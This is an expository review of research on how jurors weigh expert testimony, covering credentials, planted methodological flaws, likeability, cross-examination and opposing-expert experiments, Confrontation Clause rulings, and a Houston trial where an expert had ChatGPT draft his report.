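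Many researchers also measure how people rate the expert rather than what verdict they reach, and a change in ratings may not change verdicts. Parrott and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, showed 136 students five-minute videos of either a more knowledgeable or a less knowledgeable expert at a sentencing hearing. The students found the less knowledgeable expert more likeable, but the difference in knowledge had little effect on what sentence they favoured or whether they agreed with the expert.

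Short experiments probably exaggerate the influence of source cues, because participants have little else to go on. Hans reports that in studies of real trials, the strength of the evidence is consistently the best predictor of the verdict. In a study from the 1960s, judges agreed with their juries' verdicts in 78 per cent of both criminal and civil trials. These findings suggest that an expert's manner seldom decides a case when the other evidence is clear.

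This research is less reassuring about cases that depend on an expert. When researchers ask jurors how strong the evidence was, their answers already reflect the impression the expert made. Judges who agree with the jury may have been swayed by the same credentials. Joiner's lawsuit would have depended almost entirely on expert opinion, as Stevens's did, and in such cases jurors may have little other evidence to help them correct a mistake about the expert.

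### Whether jurors are wrong to use credentials

The law treats credentials as evidence, though psychologists tend to describe reliance on them as a shortcut. Rule 702 requires them before an expert can testify, lawyers present them to the jury, and judges tell jurors to consider the expert's training. Gittings and colleagues accept that using such information is not necessarily irrational, but they see no excuse for considering an expert's gender. A juror who cannot check toxicologists' reasoning has good reason to prefer the one who has studied the subject longer and whose work other scientists have reviewed.

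This defence justifies giving credentials some weight, but not as much as the mock jurors gave them in the PCB trial. When Fallon used complex language, their average estimate of the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer was 49 per cent with moderate credentials and 96 per cent with strong ones. In odds, that is a rise from about even to about 23 to 1. It would be justified only if the same words were some 24 times stronger as evidence when they came from the more distinguished professor. This figure is rough because the estimates are averages from small groups. Still, both versions of Fallon were qualified scientists who cited the same research, and it is hard to believe that 45 articles and an editorship could make so large a difference.

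The defence also cannot explain why Fallon's credentials stopped helping when he spoke plainly. The mock jurors could then understand what researchers had found in rats and mice, but they could not check whether the research was sound or applied to humans. They still had to take much of it on trust, so his training should still have made him somewhat more persuasive.

It also cannot explain why the distinguished Fallon was much more convincing when he used jargon. His qualifications and evidence were the same in both versions, and only his vocabulary differed.

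## Whether jurors can tell sound methods from unsound ones

A juror impressed by an eminent professor may still notice that the professor's study was badly designed. To test whether jurors respond to the quality of a study's methods, researchers give some people a sound study and others a flawed one.

### Planted flaws

McAuliff, Kovera and Núñez did this in 2009, using the same kind of harassment lawsuit and the same three types of flaw that Kovera and McAuliff had shown to judges. In the sound version of the psychologist's experiment, each man saw either a sexualised advertisement or an ordinary one, and then met a female interviewer who did not know which he had seen. The other versions each contained one flaw:

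- Every man saw a sexualised advertisement, so there was no control group.
- One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest (a confound).
- The interviewer knew which advertisement each man had seen, so her expectations could have affected the result (experimenter bias).

Mock jurors rated the evidence and the expert lower when the study lacked a control group. They did not rate the study significantly lower for a confound or experimenter bias, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts.

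A follow-up with 223 Californians found the same pattern in ratings of a study in a criminal trial, and suggests why people missed the other two flaws. A psychologist testifying for a man accused of abusing his stepdaughter described a study in which 200 ten-year-olds had a medical check-up and then answered either neutral or misleading questions about it. In the confounded version, the neutral questions covered the main events and the misleading ones covered minor details, such as what the room looked like. Nobody could tell whether the children made mistakes because the questions misled them or because they had barely noticed the room.

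Of the people who read this version, 86 per cent correctly reported afterwards that only the children in the misleading interview had answered questions about minor details. In the experimenter-bias version, 90 per cent correctly reported that the interviewer knew what result to expect. Readers still did not rate either study significantly lower than the sound one, apparently because they did not see why these facts mattered.

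A missing control group is easier to catch, since jurors need only ask what the results were compared with, but people do not always notice it. In a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only mock jurors who enjoyed demanding mental work favoured the study with a control group. A research summary in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, perhaps because of the gatekeeper effect that Schweitzer and Saks described.

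### Sample size and other marks of quality

Scientists also judge a study by its size, whether others have repeated it, and whether the researchers preregistered it, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting data. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested whether laypeople use these signs too. They asked four groups of about 90 people to imagine they were jurors. Two of the groups were made up of people with doctorates. In one case, a 16-year-old had told the police that his father dealt drugs. The father's lawyer cited research showing that suggestive questions distort memory.

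Laypeople had more confidence in research with about 1,000 participants than in research with about 10, with average ratings of 68 and 53 out of 100 in one experiment and 65 and 54 in the other. Preregistration did not affect their confidence. They also trusted a replication (a repeat of an earlier study) or a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) no more than a single original study, even though they had just read a glossary of these terms and passed a test on it. People with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than single original studies.

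Sample size is easy to use because it is a number and more is usually better. But it is a crude guide, since a study of 1,000 people without a control group cannot show what caused the result. The contrast between samples of 10 and 1,000 was also extreme, and Wiechert and colleagues acknowledge that subtler differences might have had less effect.

None of these features changed how guilty people thought the defendant was, and average guilt ratings were close to 50 out of 100 in all four groups. The features made no difference even among people with doctorates, so ignorance of science cannot be the whole explanation. Research on witnesses in general does not show whether the police distorted this boy's memory, so someone could accept the research completely and remain unsure about the father.

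### Eight questions to ask about an expert

Jurors rarely get to read a study's design. They hear a person give an opinion, so they need to know what would make it worth trusting. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that relying on an expert can be rational if the listener has answers to certain critical questions. *Exploring juror evaluations of expert opinions using the Expert Persuasion Expectancy framework* (Martire, Edmond and Navarro, 2020) adapted his questions for the courts and arrived at eight attributes. Three closely match items on Goldman's list: ability (track record), consistency (agreement among experts) and trustworthiness (interests and biases).

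In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, Younan and Martire (2021) used all eight to create a strong and a weak expert. Both testified that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again.

| Attribute | Question | Strong expert | Weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Can the field support opinions of this kind? | Used a validated method of assessing risk | Used unvalidated judgement and altered the method |
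| Field | Does the witness have training or experience in the field? | Clinical psychologist with a doctorate, educated at Yale | Psychotherapist who gave no educational credentials |
| Specialty | Does it cover this particular kind of opinion? | 14 years of training and experience in assessing violence | None |
| Ability | Does the witness give such opinions accurately? | Right 90–94% of the time | Untested, but claimed to be highly proficient |
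| Opinion | Is the opinion clear, and does the witness state its limits? | Admitted that assessments can be wrong | Admitted no uncertainty |
| Support | What evidence does the opinion rest on? | 15 hours of interviews and other records | One 30-minute interview |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Independent specialists had verified the opinion | A law enforcement official on the same case had verified it |
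| Trustworthiness | Is the witness honest and objective? | Testified equally often for each side | Worked mostly for the prosecution and already knew the defendant |

In their 2020 experiments, Martire and colleagues tested the attributes one at a time. They used reports on forensic gait analysis, in which an examiner compares how a person on video walks with how a suspect walks. In the first experiment, 437 people read a report that was either strong on all eight attributes or weak on just one. In the second, 435 people read a report that was either weak on all eight or strong on just one. Participants then rated how credible and valuable the report was and how much weight it deserved.

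The strong report became significantly less persuasive when the examiner had a poor track record, was not impartial or lacked the agreement of other experts. The weak report became significantly more persuasive when the examiner had a good track record or other experts agreed. Impartiality alone did not have this effect, which makes sense because an impartial examiner can still be incompetent.

These are sensible things to rely on, but the results for foundation are less encouraging. Learning that the field rested on weak science did not significantly reduce people's trust in an otherwise strong report. Each version had only about 48 readers, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect, and an unplanned analysis using people's own ratings of the foundation did find one. Ability can partly substitute for foundation, since an examiner who usually gets the right answer in realistic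 tests has shown that the method works when she uses it. But if nobody has tested her, jurors may rely on other experts' agreement, which can be misleading, as hair examiners agreed with one another for decades despite the weak science behind their method.

The film comedy *My Cousin Vinny* shows how easily a witness can seem to have passed a test. In 2017 Rod Rosenstein, then the US deputy attorney general, told a conference of forensic scientists that expert testimony "certainly does not require proof of a known error rate". His example was the film's Mona Lisa Vito, an out-of-work hairdresser who testifies about cars. *In What Way Are You Qualified?* (Martire, 2023) checks her against the eight attributes. Vito wins over the prosecutor by spotting a trick question about a Chevrolet engine, then explains why the tyre marks in a photograph could not have come from the defendants' car. She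 insists that this is "a fact", not an opinion.

Martire uses the film to identify three weak points in how laypeople judge experts: the foundation of the opinion, the certainty of the conclusion and experts' tendency to stray outside their field. A screenplay isn't evidence about real jurors, but the trick question is a good example of the problem, because it showed that Vito knew a great deal about engines without measuring how often she could identify a car from its tyre marks.

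### Disliked experts

In Younan and Martire's two studies, 456 people judged either the strong or the weak expert's testimony about the murderer's future violence. The researchers also varied the expert's manner. The likeable expert was modest and said "of course" when a lawyer asked him to repeat something, while the dislikeable one was condescending and complained that questions were redundant. The first study used transcripts. The second added videos of the likeable and dislikeable experts and a transcript of a neutral one. The table gives the average persuasiveness rating out of 100.

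| Expert's manner | Strong expert, first study | Weak expert, first study | Strong expert, second study | Weak expert, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 84.5 | 62.7 | 80.6 | 66.9 |
| Neutral | – | – | 83.5 | 62.8 |
| Dislikeable | 72.8 | 47.9 | 69.1 | 53.2 |

The quality of the evidence made a difference of 14 to 25 points. A dislikeable expert scored about 12 to 15 points lower than a likeable one, whether his evidence was strong or weak. So in the second study, a dislikeable expert with strong evidence did hardly better than a likeable one with weak evidence. The likeable expert did not score significantly higher than the one in the neutral transcript, and people seemed to assume that an expert was likeable until he gave them a reason to think otherwise.

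The effect of quality is encouraging for juries, but the strong expert was better on all eight attributes at once, including his credentials, so a person who noticed only his Yale connection would also have preferred him. The gait experiments are more informative on this point because they changed one attribute at a time. In both sets of experiments, the materials explicitly described the quality of the evidence, so people did not have to find a flaw themselves.

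Participants then chose between a death sentence and life in prison. The expert's manner did not reliably affect their choice. Younan and Martire report that quality had no significant effect either, but their test in the first study covered only people who had read the likeable expert, because of how they set up their statistical model. Among everyone in that study, 44 of the 112 people who read the strong expert chose death (39 per cent), compared with 26 of the 106 who read the weak one (25 per cent). A gap that large would appear about one time in fifty if quality made no difference. In the second study the rates were almost identical, at 27 and 26 per cent, so the effect of quality on sentences remains uncertain.

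### Fingerprint matches and error rates

In 2013 the law professors Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell reported two experiments on how laypeople respond to fingerprint testimony. People gave the evidence about the same weight whether the examiner simply declared a match or claimed near certainty. They gave it less weight when the examiner admitted that he could have made a mistake, although explaining the method of comparison reduced this effect.

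This casts some doubt on reforms that only change the examiner's wording. If people take every version of "match" to mean a near-certain identification, forbidding the strongest phrases will not help much unless jurors also hear about the possibility of error.

In 2019 Mitchell and Garrett gave a national sample of American adults an examiner's results on a proficiency test. People gave more weight to the opinions of examiners who had scored well, but they did not distinguish between an examiner who had wrongly declared matches and one who had missed real matches. When an examiner has declared a match, the jury mainly needs to know how often she wrongly declares one. An overall score may not show this, because an examiner could miss many real matches and almost never declare a false one.

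Consistent with these results, Koehler and colleagues found that jurors relied heavily on an examiner's experience. Nicholas Schweitzer, one of the researchers, led a study that may have been their jury simulation. Martin and Moore (2018), in *Study of Juror Judgments*, report that he showed jury-eligible people a videotaped criminal case and varied the forensic expert's expertise. According to ISHI News, a forensic science outlet, the participants deliberated to a unanimous verdict, and the examiner's experience swayed their opinions of the evidence most.

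Jurors seem to care whether an examiner is good at her job. They use her test results when they have them and may otherwise treat years of service as a substitute.

### From ratings to verdicts

People who recognise weak evidence do not always vote differently because of it. Denne, Stolzenberg and Neal (2021), in *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, studied cases in which a child had accused a man of abuse and then retracted the accusation. An expert explained that children sometimes retract true accusations. In one version he cited published research. In another he relied on "child sexual abuse accommodation syndrome", a theory that a clinician proposed in 1983 and which lacks a firm scientific basis. In the third he relied on his own experience and intuition.

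In the larger of two studies, 966 people each read one version. They correctly rated the evidence as strongest for the research (5.0 out of 7), followed by the syndrome (4.2) and intuition (3.6). Guilty votes were 65, 63 and 57 per cent, respectively. The research led to significantly more guilty votes than intuition did, but not significantly more than the syndrome did. The pattern was similar in the smaller study, where 270 people read all three versions.

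Denne and colleagues may be right that weak research still influences people who can see that it is weak, but their experiments are not a strong test of this. All three experts made the same general point and, as the law requires, offered no opinion on whether the child was telling the truth. Their testimony could remove one reason for doubt but could not show that the defendant was guilty, so even an ideal juror might not have changed her verdict much. With about 320 people in each group, the larger study could also have missed a real difference of several percentage points between the research testimony and the syndrome testimony. Because every version included an expert, nobody can tell how many people would have voted guilty without one.

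The same gap between ratings and decisions appears in the experiments on planted flaws and in Wiechert's work on memory research. A juror who notices a weakness can lower her rating by half a point, but her verdict changes only if the weakness takes her across the threshold between guilty and not guilty. A juror far from that threshold can be right to keep her verdict.

### What real juries do

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who read or watched a short case, mostly alone. *Individual versus group decision making*, a mock-jury experiment, points out that real juries are very difficult to study and mentions the Arizona Jury Project as an exception. For that project, Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar and their colleagues got permission to record the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Pima County.

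Vidmar drew on these recordings, along with interviews and case studies, in a 2005 defence of juries. He reported that jurors understood that each side had chosen its own experts, and that they did not simply defer to those experts. They checked whether the testimony was complete and consistent, compared it with the other evidence and their own experience, and argued about it with one another. Arizona lets jurors submit written questions to witnesses, and Diamond found that jurors used these questions to check one account against another.

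This is reasonable evidence that jurors don't passively follow the expert with the best degree, but the recordings cannot show whether the jurors were right about the science. About half of the trials arose from road accidents, which jurors can largely judge from ordinary experience. The jurors' methods also expose some errors better than others. They may miss a confound, because a confounded study can be internally consistent and agree with everything else the jury has heard.

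Medical malpractice cases offer a better check, because researchers can ask independent doctors how good the care was. The law professor Philip Peters reviewed studies that did this in 2007. Doctors won 80 to 90 per cent of the jury trials in which reviewers saw weak evidence of negligence, about 70 per cent of the borderline ones and about half of those with strong evidence. The verdicts therefore followed the strength of the evidence to some extent, and when juries disagreed with the reviewers, they more often favoured the doctor.

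Insurers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reached trial were probably not typical. The jurors also had help that most mock jurors lack, because lawyers on both sides had challenged the experts. Peters's figures are good evidence that trials as a whole can distinguish strong malpractice claims from weak ones, but they do not show that jurors could find the flaws in a study on their own.

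### What jurors can use and what trials give them

Laypeople use information about quality best when someone gives them a result, such as how often this examiner was right when tested, whether independent specialists reached the same answer, or how many people took part in a study. They do much worse when someone describes a procedure and they have to work out the consequences themselves. Telling jurors that an interviewer knew which men had seen the sexualised advertisements is probably not enough. Someone should add that she may have treated those men differently, and that this alone could have produced the result. The experiments described here did not test such an explanation, but it is worth trying, given the Californians who remembered the facts but missed their significance.

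An accuracy figure is useful only if the test resembled the expert's work in the case. If the expert declared a match, the figure should be the rate of false matches. Agreement among experts counts for little unless they reached it independently, as Goldman showed.

Jurors may not receive the information they need to judge an expert's methods. Martire and van Golde (2026), in *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, examined the reports and testimony of eleven experts in an Australian murder case that ended in a conviction in 2013. All eleven gave an opinion and some support for it, and ten described their training or experience. Only three provided any information about their ability, such as proficiency tests, and only one, a biologist, provided any about whether other experts would agree.

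Nine of the eleven experts covered the foundation of their work, but usually by defining terms or explaining basic science. Only one addressed whether the methods were valid. All eleven stated at least one conclusion categorically, and only the biologist gave a number for the strength of the evidence.

This was a single case, with part of the trial transcript missing, and experts' habits may have changed since 2013. But these experts covered ability and consistency least, and those were the two attributes that mattered most consistently in the gait experiments. The defence called no experts, so it had to rely on cross-examination to fill the gaps.

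## What cross-examination reveals and what it misses

A lawyer starts preparing to cross-examine an expert long before trial. She first reads his report, which in a federal civil case must disclose the facts and data he considered. She looks for what he left out and often hires her own expert to explain the rest. Then she takes his deposition, which is normally limited to seven hours. No jury is present, so she can ask open questions, such as why he ignored a particular study, because a damaging answer does her little harm. The transcript also makes it harder for him to change his account at trial.

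At trial she asks mostly leading questions, which suggest their own answers, and she tries to ask only those whose answers she already knows. They usually concern:

- **bias**, such as his fee and how often he testifies for the same side;
- **qualifications**, especially whether his training covers this kind of opinion;
- **past statements**, including his deposition, articles and testimony in other cases, which she can read aloud if he contradicts them;
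- **data**, including what he never saw and who chose what he did see;
- **method**, such as whether anyone has tested it and why he rejected other explanations.

The cross-examining lawyer can confront an expert with a passage from a textbook that the field accepts as reliable. The lawyer who called the expert may then question him again to repair any damage to his testimony.

### What the questioner needs

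Cross-examiners need a record of an expert's analysis to inspect. In a car-crash trial in Ventura County, California, the defence called a planner to argue that the injured man's future care would cost less than he claimed. Expert Institute's *$10 Million Verdict in Ventura County Car Crash Case* reports that she admitted under cross-examination to estimating the costs with ChatGPT and a hospital website's chatbot. She also disclosed that the defence lawyers had advised her not to write a report, so that the other side could not review her analysis. The questioning revealed how she had made her estimates, but the lawyer had no written analysis to check in advance.

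Since 2010, even the federal civil rules have shielded drafts of an expert's report and most of his communications with the lawyers who hired him. The rulemakers wanted experts and lawyers to be able to talk freely, but a cross-examiner may never learn that a lawyer suggested the report's crucial sentence.

A cross-examining lawyer must understand a flaw in an expert's science to expose it. The lawyers in Kovera's study wanted to exclude the psychologist whether her research was good or bad, which suggests that many would not know which questions to ask about it. Trial lawyers often hear that they should leave an expert's science alone unless they know it as well as the expert does. The advice is prudent because a clumsy question gives the expert a chance to lecture the jury, but it steers lawyers towards asking about the expert's fee and credentials instead.

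Finally, cross-examination requires a witness who has to answer. A judge can order an evasive expert to respond, but when a laboratory certificate replaces the analyst's testimony, opposing counsel cannot ask her how she cleaned her equipment.

### An experiment on attacking the person or the method

In *Individual versus group decision making* (2017), Jessica Salerno, Bette Bottoms and Liana Peter-Hagene tested whether questions about method help jurors more than personal attacks alone. They divided 192 students into 32 juries of six and played them an audio version of the PCB trial that Cooper, Bennett and Sukel had used, changed to be about a worker with colon cancer. One expert described a study linking PCBs to cancer in rats, and the other described a study that found no link.

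One of the two studies was sound. It had a control group, gave the rats PCBs in a realistic way and was published in a peer-reviewed journal. The other had none of these. Half the students heard the sound study from the plaintiff's expert and half from the defendant's, so sympathy for sick workers could not explain the results. The experts had similar credentials and fees.

In every version, the lawyers questioned both experts about their qualifications, their pay and how often they testified for that side. For half the juries, the lawyer also asked the expert with the flawed study about its missing control group, its unrealistic dosing and its lack of peer review. The students gave individual verdicts and ratings, deliberated for up to half an hour, and then gave them again.

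Salerno and colleagues combined each student's verdict and confidence into a score. A score of 22 meant complete confidence in the verdict that the sound study supported, and 1 meant complete confidence in the opposite verdict. Credibility ratings ran from 1 to 6. The averages were as follows:

| | Personal attack only, before deliberation | Personal attack only, after | Personal attack and method, before deliberation | Personal attack and method, after |
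|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of expert with sound study | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Credibility of expert with flawed study | 4.88 | 4.36 | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| Verdict score | 15.27 | 16.52 | 16.28 | 17.51 |

Before deliberation, students who had heard the questions about method rated the two experts almost equally. Afterwards, they rated the expert with the sound study 1.55 points higher. Among students who had heard only personal attacks, the final gap was 0.40 points. Deliberation after questions about method raised trust in the sound study and lowered trust in the flawed one. A safeguard should produce this effect, called sensitisation, rather than blanket scepticism, in which jurors come to doubt every expert.

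Some jurors probably saw why the flaws mattered and explained them to the others. One student, for example, pointed out that an expert had no control group and had injected his rats with larger doses than the workers received. The statistical analysis supports this explanation. Among students who heard the questions about method, changes in both experts' credibility partly explained the shift in verdicts towards the sound study.

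The verdict scores are less clear. According to the researchers' model, students who heard questions about method scored about 4 points higher overall (p = 0.002), and deliberation raised their scores by about 2 more (p < 0.001). After personal attacks alone, students who disliked demanding mental work moved nearly 4 points towards the flawed study, though not quite significantly (p = 0.058). Those who enjoyed such work did not change significantly. But the simple averages differed by only about 1 point between the two kinds of questioning, and scores rose by about 1.2 points after deliberation in both. The credibility ratings are therefore better evidence than the verdict scores that questions about method made deliberation more useful.

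The juries' decisions were also less impressive than the individual scores. Only 13 of the 32 agreed on the verdict that the sound study supported. About a fifth reached no verdict in the time allowed, so roughly as many juries agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one. This is hard to reconcile with the individual scores, which averaged about 17 out of 22 after deliberation, unless many students went along with a verdict they privately doubted.

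Another problem with the design is that the lawyer attacked the method of the flawed study but not the sound one, so students may have marked an expert down simply because somebody had criticised his research. Real lawyers attack good studies too, and a skilled one can make an ordinary limitation sound fatal. To find out whether jurors can tell fair criticism from unfair, researchers would need to let the lawyers attack both studies.

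### When talk about credentials helped

The researchers transcribed the deliberations and sorted the 1,642 comments about the experts. About 80 per cent were about the content of the testimony, and 14 per cent were about the expert as a person, including his credentials, his fee and the side he usually testified for. Juries that made proportionally more personal comments were more likely to reach the verdict that the sound study supported, although the two-route theory suggests that such comments should have distracted them.

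Juries that had heard questions about method were more likely to succeed when members who already favoured the sound study talked more about the experts themselves. The other jurors also rated these members as more persuasive. Such talk did not help members who favoured the flawed study, and it made them seem less persuasive.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that a juror who has noticed the missing control group may need more than one way to convince the others. Each jury had three people who enjoyed demanding mental work and three who did not. Some of those who did not may have found it easier to accept a remark about an expert's usual clients than an argument about rats.

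The evidence for this explanation is tentative. The overall link was barely significant (p = 0.048), and nobody assigned jurors to talk about credentials, so something else about those juries may have caused their success. Jurors also rated one another after deliberating, so they might have judged the winning side more persuasive because it had won.

If the explanation is right, it is only partly reassuring. The experts' credentials, fees and records of testifying were similar by design, so jurors could not use them to tell whose study was better. Some jurors would have reached the right verdict for an irrelevant reason. Brewer would object that their verdict was no more justified than one reached by tossing a coin, although the jurors who persuaded them had a good reason for theirs.

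### Experiments in which it failed

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. In 1999 Kovera, McAuliff and a colleague varied the quality of an expert's research in a sexual harassment case and found that cross-examination did not help mock jurors tell strong research from weak. A 1996 study led by Shari Diamond was also discouraging. Salerno and colleagues cite three other experiments in which drawing attention to weak evidence did help.

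The researchers propose that the two unsuccessful studies missed the benefit because the mock jurors did not deliberate. Their own data give this idea some support. Before deliberation, questions about method left the flawed expert about as credible as the sound one, and the difference became large only after the students had talked. If the researchers had stopped before deliberation, they might have concluded that such questions do little.

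Deliberation may not be the whole explanation. Salerno's students heard about one study with a control group and another without one, which made the omission easier to notice. Laypeople also catch a missing control group more readily than other flaws. The experiment does not show whether half an hour's discussion would have helped the students recognize a confound or an interviewer whose expectations influenced the results. A cross-examiner would have to show jurors why those flaws matter using only questions to a witness who has good reason to resist.

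Together, the experiments suggest only that questions about method can help a jury when they expose a flaw that at least some jurors understand and have a chance to explain to the others.

### The 3M expert and ChatGPT

A recent Texas case shows how much a cross-examiner can learn from a good record. On 24 January 2020, propylene gas exploded at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston and killed three people. Federal investigators traced the leak to a faulty hose and found that the plant's detection and alarm system had failed to warn workers. 3M was responsible for inspecting that system. Survivors and neighbours alleged that 3M had inspected it badly, while 3M blamed the factory's owner.

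3M hired Autenrieth, an expert from Knighthawk Engineering, and paid $90,000 for his 30-page report. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) describes how one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document, labelled a "citation overlay", that seemed to come from an AI system. Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours while he and others gathered his 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

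Autenrieth asked the chatbot to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion", CBS News reported in *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (September 2026). In *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, Koebler (2026) found from court transcripts and discovery records that Autenrieth had also asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care. On another occasion, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

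3M tried to disqualify its own expert. The plaintiffs then called him as their own witness, which is unusual, and questioned him about the prompts in front of the jury.

The wording of the prompts is known from the logs. Irish Legal News reports in *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* that Autenrieth admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had created most of his report, though he stood by his credentials. The exact share is less certain, because CBS News attributes the figure of more than 80 per cent to the plaintiffs, who also alleged that he had designed the report to favour 3M. The "0% at fault" prompt is strong evidence for that allegation, since it specified the conclusion he wanted. His question about the pictures may show that he did not recognise the equipment, or only that he wanted a description of it.

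On 10 August 2026 the jury found 3M 30 per cent responsible. It awarded $61.5 million to 24 plaintiffs, according to ABC13 Houston's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026). Casady's *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (2026) gives a slightly higher total and describes a group of 30 plaintiffs. 3M still denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

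The record does not show that the prompts decided the case. The jurors sent the judge four notes reporting that they were deadlocked 9–3 before they reached a verdict, so the questioning did not settle the matter for all of them. Other juries had already disagreed about the same explosion. One awarded $118 million against 3M in November 2025. Another decided in May 2026 that Watson Grinding alone had been negligent (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*). The August jury might have found against 3M no matter who had testified.

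The questioning showed that Autenrieth had started from his client's preferred answer. Any juror can understand why that matters, and it is much better evidence of bias than a high fee. But a biased expert can still be right, so the jurors needed other evidence to decide whether 3M had inspected the gas detectors properly. The lawyers could question Autenrieth about what he had asked ChatGPT for, but they could not question ChatGPT about how it had produced the answer.

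Similar bias often leaves no trace. If a lawyer tells an expert by telephone that the client needs to be blameless, the other side may have nothing to find. Autenrieth had typed his instructions into a program that kept them, but other experts who use AI may not leave such a complete record. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a federal case in which a judge held that the prompts an expert's team had used to choose documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions, though nobody had kept a full record of them.

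### The right to question the analyst

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against" them, which includes the right to question those witnesses. For years courts disagreed about whether the analysts who write laboratory reports counted as witnesses.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors accused Luis Melendez-Diaz of selling cocaine and used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove what the powder was. The analysts who made the certificates did not testify. The Supreme Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that the certificates were testimony, so Melendez-Diaz had a right to question the analysts.

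In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009), the state argued that cross-examination adds little when a witness reports the result of neutral scientific testing. The US Supreme Court's majority replied that analysts can be dishonest or incompetent, or can feel pressure to help the police. It cited the National Academies' 2009 report on weaknesses in forensic science. The analysts' certificates gave only a conclusion, and the defence did not even know which tests they had performed. The dissenters objected that analysts would waste days travelling to court, where they would be unlikely to remember one routine test among hundreds.

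Some prosecutors responded by calling a different analyst. In 2011 the Court ruled that a colleague who had neither performed nor observed a blood-alcohol test could not present the absent analyst's report. The colleague could describe the laboratory's usual procedures, but not what the absent analyst had done.

*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) dealt with a subtler version of the same practice. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst, had tested suspected drugs seized from a property where Jason Smith was staying, but she left the laboratory before his trial. Prosecutors instead called Greggory Longoni, who had taken no part in the tests. He read Rast's notes and report and gave what he called his independent opinion that the items were methamphetamine and cannabis.

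Arizona's courts had allowed this on the theory that Rast's statements only explained the basis of Longoni's opinion. The Supreme Court rejected that theory because Longoni had no other knowledge of the items, so his opinion had value only if Rast had run the tests and recorded them correctly. The jury was therefore hearing her statements as evidence of the facts they described. The justices sent the case back for Arizona's courts to decide whether her notes counted as testimony or were internal laboratory records, which the Sixth Amendment might not cover.

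A criminal defendant's Sixth Amendment right to cross-examine a forensic analyst has practical limits. Many states require the defendant to demand the analyst's presence before trial or lose the right to it. Most defendants plead guilty, so their cases never reach trial. Prosecutors can also have another analyst repeat the test and testify instead, if enough of the sample remains. The amendment does not apply in civil cases, where an expert can often rely on other people's work without those people appearing in court.

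Cross-examining an analyst also helps only if the lawyer knows what to ask. The FBI's hair examiners testified in person for decades, and defence lawyers could have asked how often they were wrong. Annie Dookhan was a chemist at the state laboratory whose certificates had been at issue in *Melendez-Diaz*. She reported results for drug samples she had not properly tested, and she testified falsely that she had a master's degree in chemistry. Cross-examination did not expose her. Her laboratory discovered in 2011 that she had taken samples from the evidence room without signing for them, and in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases connected with her work.

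## Opposing experts

A cross-examining lawyer can only ask questions, and usually understands the science less well than the witness. An opposing expert can reanalyse the data, repeat a test if enough of the sample remains, and explain the findings to the jury in his own words. CSAFE points out that in fingerprint cases, a defence expert can give jurors information that a lawyer could not easily get from the prosecution's witness.

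Jurors may also take a criticism more seriously when it comes from a scientist. In a 2015 experiment by Eastwood and Caldwell, 155 mock jurors read about a sexual assault trial, most of them in a version where a prosecution expert overstated a match between hairs. In some versions, a defence expert explained that hair comparison is subjective and that hairs from different people can look alike. In others, the judge explained this. The defence expert made people less likely to convict, but the judge's explanation did not affect verdicts. The researchers suggested that people trusted the expert's scientific training more than the judge's experience, according to Scobie's doctoral thesis, *Considering Forensic Science* (2018). With only 155 people split into five groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the judge's explanation.

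### How to tell sensitisation from scepticism

A fall in convictions does not show whether an opposing expert caused sensitisation or only made jurors distrust experts in general (blanket scepticism). To tell the two apart, researchers need a sound and a flawed version of the first expert's work, and they must test each version with and without an opposing expert. Suppose that mock jurors rate the first expert's credibility from 1 to 7. These invented averages show the two possible results:

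| | Sound study | Flawed study | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Opposing expert causes sensitisation | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Opposing expert causes blanket scepticism | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The rating of the flawed study falls by two points either way, so a researcher who tested only that version could not tell which had happened. The informative figure is the change in the gap:

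(sound − flawed, with an opposing expert) − (sound − flawed, without one).

An opposing expert may help jurors tell flawed evidence from sound evidence (sensitisation) or make them doubt both equally (blanket scepticism). The difference between the expert's effect on flawed evidence and on sound evidence is 2.3 points for sensitisation and zero for blanket scepticism. Eastwood and Caldwell could not calculate this difference because the hair evidence in their study was always flawed.

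### Levett and Kovera's experiments

Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera ran this test in 2008. Members of the public read one of nine versions of a child sexual abuse trial transcript. In each, a defence psychologist presented research on how leading questions make children's reports less accurate. The research was sound, lacked a control group or had a confound. The prosecution called no opposing expert, one who did not discuss the study's methods, or one who explained why control groups and balanced questions matter.

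People convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert, and they found the defence psychologist less credible and trustworthy. Neither the quality of the study nor the content of the rebuttal made any difference. This is blanket scepticism, and it occurred even though the opposing expert who discussed the study's methods conceded when the research was sound, which a real expert hired to attack it might not do.

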